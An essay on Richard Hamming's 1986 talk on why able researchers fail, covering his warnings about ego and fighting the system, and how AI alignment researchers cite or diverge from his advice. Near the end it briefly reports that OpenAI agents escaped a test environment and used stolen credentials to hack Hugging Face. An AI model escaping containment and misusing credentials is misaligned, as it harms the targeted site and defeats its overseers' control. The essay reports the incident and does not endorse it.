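# Richard Hamming on researchers who insist on doing it their own way, and how AI alignment researchers use his advice

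## What Hamming argued in 1986

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician whose 1950 paper on error-correcting codes opened a new field within information theory. These codes add check digits to a message so that a machine can find and correct a wrong digit. Hamming took his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1942, ran the IBM calculating machines for the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, and in 1946 joined Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He stayed thirty years, then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. He also gave a talk, many times and in several versions, about why some scientists do great work while others with as much talent do not. AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, are among those who cite it as career advice.

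The standard version of Hamming's advice is Hamming (1986), *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a seminar he gave on 7 March 1986 at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a research company formed in the breakup of the Bell telephone system. He told the audience of about 200 staff and visitors that envy had led him to study great scientists. At Los Alamos he kept the computers running so that the physicists could get back to physics. He watched Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer there and wanted to know why they were so different from him. He kept studying the question at Bell Labs by reading biographies and asking colleagues how they had come to do what they did. His evidence therefore consists of stories, mostly about people he knew. He admitted that he had never dared to ask people who had not achieved greatness whether they thought greatness was worth the effort.

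Most of the talk is about what successful scientists do. They work very hard, keep their office doors open, present their results carefully and, above all, work on important problems. Hamming used to eat lunch with the Bell Labs chemists. He first asked them what the important problems of their field were, then which of those they were working on, and finally why they were doing their work if it was neither important nor likely to become so. They did not welcome him back. One of them, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer and soon afterwards became head of his department. People now call his challenge to the chemists the Hamming question. The story also shows that Hamming could be tactless, which is relevant to his later comments on other people's manners.

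### The defects

Late in the talk, Hamming asked why so many people of great promise fail. He said that quite a few mathematicians at Bell Labs were far more able than he was but produced less. The first reason he gave was a lack of drive and commitment. In his view, people who do research during the day and go home to other things produce good work, but seldom the kind that wins a Nobel Prize. The second reason was what he called "personality defects."

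The first of these was wanting total control. Hamming had met a man in Irvine, California, who had run a computing center and was on temporary assignment as a special assistant to the university's president, a job with an obvious future. The man kept his letters in stacks around the office, knew where each one was, typed the replies on his own word processor, and boasted of how much he got done without the secretary's interference. Hamming privately asked the secretary about this, and she said that of course she could not help, since she never got the mail. The method may well have been efficient for one day's letters, but Hamming told the man that it would take him only as far as one person can go single-handedly, and the man never went any further. A person who works with the system, Hamming said, can go "as far as the system will support you." By "the system" he meant the managers, staff,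 rules and services of the institution around a researcher.

Hamming illustrated the next defect, "ego assertion," with an example from his own life. By this he meant insisting on one's own way in matters such as dress or manners, in ways that hurt one's work. In his early days at Bell Labs, he used a rented IBM machine at 590 Madison Avenue in New York. He had come from Los Alamos and still wore western clothes, with big slash pockets and a bolo tie. He vaguely sensed that he was getting worse service than other people, so he began to keep track. Users waited their turn, but when a slot opened, the secretaries rushed off and found someone else to fill it. No vice president at IBM had told them to give Hamming a bad time, and he had not mistreated them. He concluded that he was not dressing the way they felt a person in that place should. He changed his clothes and got much better service.

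Hamming's story compares one person, himself, before and after a change, and he gave no figures. An obvious alternative explanation is that the secretaries had got used to him. He said the improvement came the moment he changed, which counts against that explanation, but he was recalling it decades later.

John Tukey, a statistician who divided his time between Bell Labs and Princeton, dressed casually almost everywhere. Hamming said that when Tukey walked into an important office, it took the man behind the desk a long time to realize that he had better listen. Hamming thought Tukey "paid a terrible price needlessly." Tukey is an awkward example, though, because his clothes did not keep him from first-class work. Earlier in the same talk, Hamming describes him as a genius and recalls storming into the office of their boss, Hendrik Bode, to ask how anybody his own age could know as much as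 Tukey did. Hamming claimed only that things would have gone better and more simply if Tukey had bent a little, and nobody can check whether that is true.

In these stories, a researcher needs something, such as a slot on a machine or a hearing from an executive, from people who have no part in the research and often cannot judge it. A researcher who doesn't look or behave as those people expect waits longer or has to win over a hostile listener, and then goes through the same thing at the next office. Each instance of "I am going to do it my way" causes little trouble, but Hamming thought this "small steady price" added up to an enormous total over a career. Elsewhere in the talk he compared knowledge to compound interest, because each hour of work makes the next one more productive, but he did not address whether the trouble caused by ego assertion compounds in the same way.

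He also told a story about the opposite policy. At Murray Hill, the main Bell Labs site, he made an effort to joke with the secretaries and be friendly. One day he needed something copied, but all the copying services there were busy. His secretary telephoned someone at Holmdel, another Bell Labs site, drove the company car an hour to get there, had the copying done and drove back.

Clothes were a small matter beside the next defect, which was fighting the system for years on end. Bell Labs once moved its library from the middle of the Murray Hill building to the far end, and a friend of Hamming's put in a request for a bicycle. After a while the organization sent him a map of the grounds and asked him to mark the paths he would take, so that it could insure him. A few weeks later it wanted to know where he would store the bicycle and how he would lock it. He saw that the questions would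 never stop, and gave in. He later became president of Bell Laboratories. (The editor of an annotated web edition, Hamming (1986), *You And Your Research*, guesses that the friend was Ian Ross.)

Barney Oliver, another colleague, noticed that the *Proceedings* of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional society, was too tall for the official Bell Labs shelf. Since nobody could change the shelf, he wrote a letter asking the IEEE to change the size of the journal because so many of its members worked at Bell Labs. He sent the letter to his boss for a signature and got back a signed carbon copy, but never found out whether the original was sent. Hamming liked that both men made a gesture of this kind, had some fun with it and went back to work. He said able people do this, while "many a second-rate fellow" carries it through to warfare.

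Hamming expected the reply that somebody has to change the system, and he agreed. But he asked his listeners to choose between reforming the system and doing first-class science, because very few of them had the ability to do both. He advised them to leave the reform to somebody else. The bicycle story supports this advice less than it seems to. The man who dropped his request rose to run the laboratory, but Hamming said in the discussion afterwards that a great researcher will not end up as president of the company. So the story is evidence that abandoning a petty fight does a career no harm, but it has little to do with doing great science.

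The last defect in this group was anger, which Hamming discussed briefly and without a story. "Amusement, yes, anger, no," he said. He thought angry scientists misdirected their anger and should cooperate with the system rather than struggle against it all the time.

### How far the advice goes

Hamming heavily qualified this advice. "I didn't say you should conform," he told the audience. He said the *appearance* of conforming gets a person a long way, which means meeting other people's expectations in outward matters while keeping one's own judgment about the research. The right appearance depends on the audience. He said that to speak at the MIT computer center, he would wear a bolo and an old corduroy jacket, the same sort of clothes that had lost him machine time on Madison Avenue. By 1986 he could also conform less, since as an "old colorful character" he now got better service than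 other people. He seems to have enjoyed the role. A biographical note in a booklet edition of *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) quotes a colleague from Monterey who remembered his red plaid sport coat and bad jokes.

He also said that a certain amount of rebellion is sensible, and that almost all scientists enjoy teasing the system for the love of it. He conceded that a person cannot be original in one area without being original in others. This is a real difficulty for his case, because if odd clothes and new ideas come from the same disposition, a scientist who suppresses the first may lose some of the second. Hamming got around it by arguing that many scientists let their quirks harm them far more than the satisfaction is worth. He said, "I'm not against all ego assertion; I'm against some." His only guidance for telling which kind was which was to be clear with yourself about how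 much of a fight is amusement and how much is waste.

Hamming thought researchers could work with the system without obeying it. He advised anyone who wanted to do something to do it and present the boss with an accomplished fact, since asking first was an easy way to get a "no."

Hamming's own dealings with managers were patient and a little sly. A military man once demanded some answers by the end of Friday. Hamming had promised his computing time to a group of scientists, so he offered to do the job over the weekend and deliver it on Monday. The man complained to Hamming's boss, Sergei Schelkunoff, who told Hamming he had to run it. Hamming agreed, on the condition that Schelkunoff stay in his office on Friday afternoon and watch the man leave the building. Late that day Hamming handed over the answers, then joined Schelkunoff and pointed out that the man was going home without them. On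 Monday Schelkunoff telephoned the man to ask whether he had come in over the weekend. The man, who would have had to sign in, admitted that he had not. After that Schelkunoff let Hamming set his own deadlines.

When Hamming wanted more computing capacity, he turned away scientists from other departments who asked for help and told them to complain to their own vice presidents. The complaints soon reached his vice president, and he got the capacity. He also lent out programmers on the condition that any resulting paper thank the programmer by name. A couple of years later, he went through a year of the *Bell System Technical Journal* and counted the share of articles that thanked a programmer. He took the figure to his boss as proof of how central computing had become, and the boss gave in. Hamming also spent ten years pressing management to take the big computer out of the research department,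 where running it left no time for research. When he succeeded, he was, in his words, "persona non grata." He then persuaded Ed David, a research manager, to give the researchers a small machine instead, and he credited that decision with leading to the Unix operating system.

Hamming spent ten years on that, so he was plainly reforming the system. But he fought over things his research depended on, such as machine time and deadlines, and did not think the bicycle or the shelf was worth a fight. He also saw management as a way to change things. Asked to compare it with research, he recalled that Bode had become a department head because he had a vision of what mathematics at Bell Labs should be, and saw that it would not happen unless he made it happen. Hamming said that people whose vision is larger than they can carry out alone have to move toward management.

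Hamming's freedom came late, and he had to earn it. The annotated edition of the talk quotes a 1995 lecture in which he recalled doing his work on error-correcting codes at home, on his own time. In the same lecture, he described an instructor at Nebraska who asked to teach less so that he could do research. The department head replied that he would relieve the instructor of teaching once the instructor had done the research.

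### Stubbornness about the research itself

In the research itself, Hamming wanted people to think independently rather than fit in. Great scientists, he said, usually had independent thoughts when young and the courage to pursue them. His model of courage was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with whom he once shared an office. Shannon wanted to prove that good codes exist but did not know how to build one. So he asked how well a code chosen at random would do on average, and showed that the average can be made as good as one likes, which means at least one code must be that good. Hamming thought only a man of "infinite courage" would have tried it. He also praised emotional commitment, because he thought a mind with nothing else to work on would keep working on the problem overnight. And he advised people to get a problem clear and then refuse to look at anyone else's solution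 until they had thought out their own.

*You and your research*, a shorter article Hamming wrote in 1993, described giving up too soon and never giving up as errors, and called the second quite common. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory and died without finding one. Hamming wrote that people who persist are stubborn if they turn out to be wrong and "strong willed" if they turn out to be right. Because this distinction depends on the outcome, researchers can't use it to decide in advance whether to persist.

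Hamming also used his ego to make himself work, whereas by his account some of Tukey's had gone into wearing a casual jacket. Hamming called himself egotistical, and according to the biographical note in the booklet, some of his colleagues agreed. Before a sabbatical, he told all his friends that he would come back with a finished book, because he knew he would be ashamed to return without it. He also promised people answers by Tuesday with no idea how to get them, and by Sunday night he was thinking very hard.

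### What Hamming dropped

Hamming closed the formal part of the talk by summarizing why people with greatness within reach fail. They do not work on important problems, do not get emotionally involved, do not try to turn a hard problem into an easier one that still matters, and make excuses, chiefly about luck. He did not mention total control, ego assertion, the system or anger. He was speaking informally, so the omission may not mean much, but it fits the order he had given earlier, with commitment first and personality second.

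The passage is also missing from later versions, including the 1993 article. Hamming (1997) reworked the talk as the thirtieth and last chapter of *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, leaving out the personality defects, the Irvine administrator, the western clothes, Tukey's dress, the bicycle and the shelf. The abstract for his lecture *You and Your Research*, given in Monterey on 6 June 1995, matches the chapter's opening, so he had begun the new text by then (Hamming 1995). He kept the choice about reform but made it sharper. He wrote that he had changed Bell Labs significantly without spending much effort on trivial details, and he asked readers whether they wanted to reform the trivia of an old organization or create the new one. This choice is no longer between science and reform, as it was in 1986, and it describes his own career better. He also referred readers to earlier chapters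 for the "gentle art of educating your bosses."

Many readers will not know that the version they read leaves out Hamming's remarks about clothes. The booklet has the Bellcore date on its cover but prints the 1997 chapter inside. The website Farnam Street's page for Hamming (1986), *You and Your Research*, also gives the chapter, under the heading "Transcript", followed by the actual questions and answers from Bellcore. Both versions include the Hamming question, Shannon's courage and the open door.

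## How alignment researchers use the talk

Alignment researchers who cite Hamming usually cite the Hamming question, as advice on choosing a project. A few also use his remarks on open doors and on management. Hardly any mention his remarks on ego or on fighting the system.

### Choosing a problem

A doctoral student in AI safety included Hamming's question in a guide for other doctoral students on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The student tells readers to write a personal research agenda, different from their supervisor's, and to set aside at least a day for the first draft. The agenda should explain how the research would reduce existential risks from AI, how it relates to other people's work and how each project fits into it. The student then suggests using Hamming's question to check the projects. Unlike the chemists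 Hamming questioned over lunch, these readers ask themselves the question and can compare their answers with a written plan. The student also softens the question by advising readers to mix in smaller problems that will yield results, since very junior researchers are unlikely to solve hard, important ones.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who studies attacks on machine learning, makes a similar concession in *How to win a best paper award* (2026). He quotes Hamming's question to argue against doing research to get a conference paper. But he thinks only one or two of his own papers a year could be great, and he writes the others because writing good-enough papers is how he finds the important ideas.

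Carlini calls luck the most important thing of all, while Hamming argued that it could not explain people like Einstein and Shannon, who did good work again and again. Carlini's own career suggests that a run of successes can come partly from having a skill when it is needed. A decade ago, he won several best-paper awards for breaking the defenses of image-recognition systems. He says he is better at it now but would win none, because the world doesn't need any more such attacks.

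"Hamming problems" has become a term on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. One researcher, whom people often ask to judge their project ideas, gives tackling these problems as the first principle, meaning the hard parts of alignment, such as understanding agency in general or what goes on inside a trained neural network. The researcher says that most people who call themselves alignment researchers look for clever ways around the hard parts, such as hoping that a future AI will deal with them, arguing that there is no time, or recruiting other people to the field. The researcher adds that a part that looks fairly solvable is probably not one of the hard ones.

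Hamming used nearly the opposite test. He told the Bellcore audience that he and his colleagues had not worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, however large the consequences of solving it. By that standard, a part of alignment that nobody has any idea how to solve is not yet an important problem. But Hamming also described scientists who could not solve a problem, studied why, and got an important result that way. The LessWrong principle is closer to that approach, since its proponent values failed ideas mainly for revealing the recurring obstacle.

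One reader worried that if everybody attacked the hard parts directly, nobody would build the partial safeguards that could add a layer of protection. Another suggested picking the easiest complete route to safe AI and then working on its hardest step, because other people are least likely to solve that one. The researcher agreed that the term meant those steps. The principle is therefore more modest than it first sounds, because a researcher can leave a hard part alone if the chosen route does not need it. People who disagree about the route will still disagree about which problems are Hamming problems.

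### The open door

Hamming noticed that people who worked with their office door closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on. People who kept the door open were interrupted more but picked up clues about what was important. He claimed a fairly good correlation between open doors and important work, but gave no figures. He also admitted that he could not prove cause and effect, since a closed door might just be a sign of a closed mind.

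The two explanations lead to different advice. If the interruptions are what helps, anybody can benefit from opening the door. If an open door only reflects its owner's curiosity, an incurious person who opens it will be interrupted more and gain little.

An interruption could also help the visitor a great deal. Bill Pfann came into Hamming's office one day with some equations and a vague idea about zone melting, a way of purifying materials. He did not know much mathematics and had trouble explaining himself. Hamming took the problem home, did a little work on it, and then showed Pfann how to use the computers to get his own answers. Pfann's department gave him almost no recognition, but he later won all the prizes in his field.

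The student who wrote the PhD guide repeats the open-door observation without naming Hamming, but does explain that most of the guide's advice comes from other people and goes unattributed. The student writes that keeping your "door (mind) open" won't make you more capable but may help you know which problems to work on. Adding "mind" in brackets merges the habit of leaving the door open with having an open mind, which Hamming gave as an alternative explanation. The student also leaves out the interruptions, and elsewhere advises readers to keep a few days a week free of meetings and to answer messages in bulk. That may be a sensible compromise, but Hamming's correlation was about people who left the door open.

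### Moving into management

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post on managing researchers opens with Hamming's remarks about vision and management, including that the bigger the vision, the farther into management a person has to go. The post then cites an article in which 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, named a shortage of research managers as a bottleneck in AI safety.

Hamming began by telling his audience that the talk was about how individuals do research, not about managing it. He made the remark about vision in the discussion afterwards, and in the same answer he said he had avoided management because he preferred to do what he could do single-handedly. So the remark is advice for people who already have a large vision. A researcher with a modest project might still decide to manage because the field is short of managers, but that is a separate argument that depends on whether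 the shortage is real.

The contributor advises explaining why a piece of research matters and letting the team decide how to do it. Poor managers, the contributor says, want a team of clones and want to oversee every moment of work. The contributor had heard of one technical manager who has the team write down each morning what they will achieve by the end of the day, write again in the evening, and prepare slides for a weekly one-to-one meeting. The team is unhappy about it. The administrator in Irvine who kept his mail from his secretary also had trouble leaving work to other people, though in his case the work was his own.

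### Ego and the system

No alignment organization or training program appears to cite Hamming on ego assertion or on fighting the system, but the passages do turn up on the blogs and forums where people discussed AI risk early on. In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, the essayist Gwern Branwen recalls that the economist Robin Hanson advised contrarians to conform in most ways and break with convention in a few carefully chosen ones. Under one of Hanson's posts on the subject, a reader pasted in Hamming's stories about the western clothes, Tukey and the bicycle. Another reader objected to Hanson's advice, saying that a weirdo has to make a deliberate effort to conform. This is a fair objection to Hamming too, since he only had to change his clothes and considered the disadvantages of standing out without considering the effort of fitting in.

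LessWrong users briefly debated Hamming's choice between reforming the system and doing first-class science after somebody posted it as a quotation. One user replied that a first-class scientist gains status and resources, which help in fighting the system later. Another answered that you still have to become a first-class scientist first. A third user gave two counterexamples: Craig Venter, who opposed the US National Institutes of Health and raised private money to do research his own way, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who worked outside academia with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. This user had not yet read the talk, and after reading it conceded that Hamming accepted some fights and only warned against those that don't matter much. I think many readers would say this concedes too much, since neither man was fighting over something trivial. Both left the system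 and found support elsewhere, an option missing from the choice Hamming offered in 1986.

A LessWrong contributor who admits to struggling to do even mediocre research has written a long reflection on the 1986 talk. The reflection is about research in general, not alignment. The contributor describes ego as asserting one's own brilliance or defending one's turf, which is a different fault from wearing a bolo tie on Madison Avenue. The contributor also thinks fighting the system is less of a concern in academia, where faculty have a good deal of autonomy. That may be true of professors, but doctoral students depend heavily on a supervisor.

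### Similar advice from other sources

Several researchers give advice that resembles Hamming's but rests on their own experience. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, supervises people who are new to the field. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well and gives each item a rough weight: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for driving the project's direction, 5% for clear communication and 5% for everything else.

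Perez wants people to notice when they are going slowly and ask for help "quickly and shamelessly." He also wants them to come to the weekly meeting with next steps so good that he only has to approve them. He lists asking for help under speed, because it saves time, but puts being receptive to feedback in the last 5%. So pleasant manners matter little in his scheme, and pride does harm mainly when it stops someone from asking for help. Like Hamming, he approves of people who try a promising idea without permission and then show a working prototype.

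One reader asked whether Perez's weights still hold now that AI agents can run experiments quickly for anyone. Perez gives 45% to speed of implementation alone, which is probably too high today. If so, deciding what to run is a larger part of the work, and advice from other people may be more useful for that than help with code.

Carlini also recommends working with other people, though without drawing on Hamming. He writes that good collaborators catch mistakes, push back on bad ideas and bring skills he lacks. His prize-winning paper on copying a neural network began when he heard a talk by the cryptographer Adi Shamir and asked whether the work could go in a particular direction. Shamir didn't know how. Carlini spent the next 12 hours on a partial solution and emailed it to him, and they wrote the paper together. Carlini uses the story to argue that people are far more likely to answer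 an email that has work in it. He got help by offering something first, as in Hamming's loan of programmers.

Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a doctorate in AI governance, asks newcomers to give up more. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* (Shevlane, 2021) compares a new researcher to a startup founder, who should test cheap versions of a product on customers and change course quickly. He thinks 80 to 100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad, so he suggests writing down at least ten and asking somebody senior to rank the best few, since a person shown only one idea may just be polite about it. He also advises beginners to work where they can get supervision and to fit into an established line of research.

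His best evidence is a day he spent collecting researchers' tweets about OpenAI's decision to limit the release of its language model GPT-2, when he was supposed to be doing something else. Colleagues were surprisingly excited, so he built part of his doctorate on the subject. But when an early version of his idea about giving people controlled access to AI models got a lukewarm response, he wrote the paper anyway, and people became excited once they saw a draft. He says he had more experience by then and could trust his own ideas a little more.

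Hamming conformed only in outward matters, but Shevlane asks beginners to defer on the research itself, at least for a while. One commenter objected that some young researchers have great ideas, and that the best early-career work in AI safety seems to come from curiosity and ignoring authority. Another disagreed, guessing that more than 95% of incoming AI doctoral students at Berkeley have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense, often because they don't know the existing work.

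### Weirdness points

A 2014 post on the Effective Altruism Forum spread the idea of "weirdness points," a metaphor for people's limited tolerance of someone's unusual behavior and ideas. The post bases its argument on the halo effect, the tendency to let one impression of a person affect all the others. People take you less seriously if one thing about you seems odd, but are more willing to consider an odd belief if you seem normal in most other ways. Someone who asks friends to donate half their income, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will therefore meet a lot of resistance, and would do better to pick one. The writer also advised dressing conventionally, so as not to use up points on clothes, and admitted that the evidence was not strong.

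The 2014 post comes close to Hamming's view of Tukey's clothes, but it is about persuading the public rather than getting on with research. Its advice also includes promoting more normal policies that are almost as good. A researcher who chose research problems that way would give up the independence that Hamming wanted to protect.

Branwen applies the idea to writing, arguing that the stranger the content is, the plainer the form should be. He contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom with Yudkowsky, who wrote about many of the same ideas in a more unusual style and was mocked far more. He concedes that the pattern might only show that people dislike unpopular theories. He also cites Jürgen Schmidhuber as a warning. Schmidhuber's laboratory did much of the groundwork for modern AI, but Branwen thinks he lost the rewards by being unpleasant. Like Tukey, Schmidhuber still did first-class work,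 so his example shows a loss of recognition and influence more than of scientific output.

Branwen also thinks that a writer can gain more points through careful polish or a link with a prestigious institution, as Bostrom did with Oxford. A later post on the forum goes further, arguing that treating the supply as fixed makes people too timid. It argues that each time Elon Musk succeeded at something strange, people became readier to believe in the next strange thing. Presentation matters too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a book about the risks of advanced AI that a reviewer found bizarrely normal. And a group that spends years looking conventional may come to dislike unusual ideas itself. Musk is a poor guide for a beginner, because his example leaves out the people who tried strange things and failed. But the argument fits the older Hamming, who could get away with conforming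 less.

Another critic accepted that the idea has some merit, especially for people in policy work, but thought it had done harm as a slogan. The critic had always been seen as weird, largely for reasons beyond anyone's control, and after reading about weirdness points began to feel that every odd act damaged the whole movement, which made the critic less confident and more afraid to do anything. If everyone has a set number of points, people who are neurodivergent or look unusual have used up many of theirs before they speak, and they can't regain them by dressing differently.

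## The case for doing it your own way

Shevlane asks beginners to defer for a while on the research itself. Other alignment researchers give newcomers nearly the opposite advice. One example is the *Alignment Research Field Guide* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI researchers wrote it for MIRIx groups, which are small independent groups that meet to work on alignment. Its first section has the same title as Hamming's talk, "You and your research," though the guide does not name him.

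### Explorers, not exploiters

MIRI objects to the idea that newcomers should first study what others have worked out and then add to it. There is always more to read, and beginners can't easily tell in advance how much is enough, so they hesitate endlessly or rely too much on established authorities. Its guide recommends "throwing out the whole question of authority" and following whatever lines of thought hold their interest.

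In practice, a person or group lists things that confuse them or that they don't know how to do, and picks the most interesting one. They write down everything they think they know about it, without worrying at first whether it is true, then make the claims more precise until each is definitely true or false. Anyone who can't think of a question should assume they know how to solve the whole problem, and explain the solution until they get stuck.

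Hamming asked the chemists what the important problems of their field were. MIRI tells readers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" rather than what the field's open questions are. It also warns against trying to work out from the top down what the field as a whole needs, which is more or less what answering Hamming's question requires. Hamming was talking to the staff of a research company, while MIRI was writing for people who may have one free afternoon. But MIRI also trusts curiosity far more than he did. It encourages readers to let irrelevant-looking mathematics distract them, because it may turn out to matter and builds their ability anyway. A beginner could spend years on pleasant puzzles this way. The main safeguard is MIRI's advice to keep asking what they would need to know to solve the whole problem.

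MIRI does not want a hundred bright people asking the same questions from the same assumptions. It wants "explorers, not exploiters." In the study of decisions under uncertainty, exploiting means using the best option found so far, and exploring means trying others in case one is better. Exploiting often works well in a mature field, because earlier researchers have tested the assumptions. In alignment, nobody knows which assumptions are right, so a shared mistake could ruin everybody's work.

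Suppose any one approach has a 2% chance of working. A hundred people who take the same approach have roughly a 2% chance between them. If they take a hundred unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one works is about 87%. The actual gain is smaller, because real approaches overlap and a hundred people would get further with one approach than a single person could.

By the same arithmetic, each individual explorer has a 98% chance of failing. Hamming was telling people how to do great work themselves, whereas MIRI was mainly concerned with solving the problem. The guide opens by asking readers which policy would do the most good if everybody like them followed it. Someone who reasons that way might choose an approach because nobody else is taking it. People who need a job next year have less reason to do so.

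Hamming and MIRI give similar advice about reading. When asked how much effort should go into library work, Hamming described a very smart colleague at Bell Labs who read everything and could supply references on any subject. Hamming had predicted that no effect would ever be named after this colleague, because people who read others' work all the time come to think the way those others thought. MIRI suggests that groups spend less than half of their meetings, and ideally less than a third, on existing material.

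Both thought researchers could be independent without working alone. In MIRI's model of a good conversation, one person tries to explain a half-formed idea while another restates it, takes notes and asks about anything confusing. The listener holds back criticism until the idea is clear. Hamming chose the people he talked to carefully and avoided those he called "sound absorbers," who say yes to everything and let new ideas die.

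MIRI also wants its groups to have a good deal of structure, including a president elected at the first large meeting and someone who can turn people away without explanation. The guide compares a group to a martial arts academy, where students begin by following small instructions and later earn a say in their own training. It advises leaders to trust their instincts about who suits the group, which could easily bring back the shared assumptions MIRI wants to avoid.

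### Deferring as little as possible

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts on the Alignment Forum as tsvibt, spent about a decade on what he considers the hard core of alignment. He wrote his advice to newcomers in a day and warns that he states it confidently without giving evidence. He does not recommend the work, because he thinks stopping research on more capable AI matters more.

Benson-Tilsen believes that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution to AI alignment, so newcomers have no authority whose answer they can safely copy. He calls it normal and necessary that they already defer to others on many important questions. But he thinks this deference will probably keep them from contributing much, so they should find out where they are deferring and gradually stop. He is most concerned about background assumptions, because these determine what a person investigates afterwards.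 For example, someone might study a chess-playing AI at length before realizing that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. People can go years without questioning such an assumption, and by then they are too settled in their research to change.

From lunch on Fridays, Hamming discussed only "great thoughts," such as how computers would change science. He estimated that this took a tenth of his time. The routine helped him see that he had believed one thing was important and spent all week working on another.

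Benson-Tilsen advises readers to study what others in the field have concluded while continuing to doubt the assumptions behind those conclusions. He complains that few researchers study the important questions, and that when they share what they have learned, others don't build on it. He also warns against the "Outside the Box" Box, in which a newcomer asks what alignment even is, or what an AI should be aligned to. He agrees that these questions have no satisfactory answers, but he thinks people often ask them because they challenge the assumptions that are easiest to doubt, and so avoid hearing what somebody in the field is trying to tell them. This resembles asserting one's ego through clothes, because the newcomer enjoys standing apart but loses the benefit of other people's work.

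Benson-Tilsen wants people to be just as hard on their own ideas. In an exercise called Builder/Breaker, a researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two more and breaking those too. He also wants researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. Shevlane would have somebody senior weed out a beginner's bad ideas, but Benson-Tilsen's argument implies that a senior researcher may share the beginner's mistaken assumption.

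Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important problems are hard for other people to see or assess, so researchers who work on them get less funding, fewer positions and less mentorship. Dressing differently would not help them, because these disadvantages come from the problem itself. Clearer explanation might help, and Hamming thought that at least half of a researcher's time should go into presentation. But a funder who understands a vague problem may still prefer one with measurable results. Benson-Tilsen advises people to balance the hard problems with some more conventional work, leave themselves a way to retreat, and avoid unnecessary sacrifices. He would rather they openly decide that the sacrifices are too great than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard parts.

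### Hamming among the troublemakers

Hamming's early career also supports doing it your own way. When he arrived at Bell Labs, the mathematics department had recently hired Shannon, Donald Ling and Brockway McMillan. He and these three were all about thirty and called themselves the Young Turks. "We were first-class troublemakers," Hamming recalled. He said they did unconventional things in unconventional ways and still got valuable results, so management "had to tolerate us" and often left them alone. The quotation appears in the IEEE Computer Society's online biography, *Richard Wesley Hamming*, which credits Tekla Perry's profile in the May 1993 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. Hamming was 78 by then and was describing events from more than forty years earlier.

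Hamming also chose his own work. Bell Labs had hired him for elasticity theory, but he spent more and more of his time on computers, which led to his best-known work. Several times he became head of a department of researchers, and he transferred them to other jobs in the laboratories as fast as he could because he was too busy doing what he wanted to give them the attention they deserved. He called his avoidance of management one of his biggest failures. One former colleague told Perry that Hamming was "very hard to work with" because he did a lot of broadcasting and not a lot of listening.

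Hamming advised scientists to work with the system, but by his own account he had made management put up with him. Making trouble didn't hold back his friends Ling and McMillan either, and both became vice-presidents. But all four people in the story succeeded. Management would have had no reason to tolerate a troublemaker whose unconventional work led nowhere, and Hamming doesn't mention anyone like that.

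Hamming gave the managers more credit in a 1987 letter. Robert Lucky, who had joined Bell Labs in 1961, had written a column asking why so many people in its 1952 directory became famous. Hamming replied, in a letter that Ismail reproduces in full in *Hamming's reflection*, that the managers had been through similar experiences and so were probably more sympathetic to unconventional behavior. He said they deserved much credit for letting the Young Turks work as they did. He wrote that the department's next recruits were perhaps more able but produced less, and he thought they had missed some of the opportunities the Young Turks had. He concluded that nobody could create that situation again. If Hamming is right, the Young Turks owed their freedom partly to unusual managers, and a researcher who copies their behavior elsewhere may find managers less patient.

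### When the institution decides what the research does

Hamming's advice to leave reform to somebody else was reasonable at Bell Labs, where an error-correcting code worked just as well however the lab was run. The advice depends on the assumption that an institution's direction has little effect on whether its research does good. Safety researchers inside AI companies may dispute this. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency in a model prevents harm only if the company acts on the result, and a method for monitoring models is of little use if the company then builds models that nobody can monitor. Safety staff may also be the first to see a risk, and if each of them leaves it to somebody else, nobody will raise it.

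OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows what can be at stake, though neither side appears to have invoked Hamming. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

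OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust," after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI did not publish the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

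Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, that they had kept to their jobs and to the working norms of the time. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. They added that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation.

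Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes being able to follow their written reasoning. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and understood that senior people supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

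Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues wrote that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that the department failed to do so. They also wrote that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

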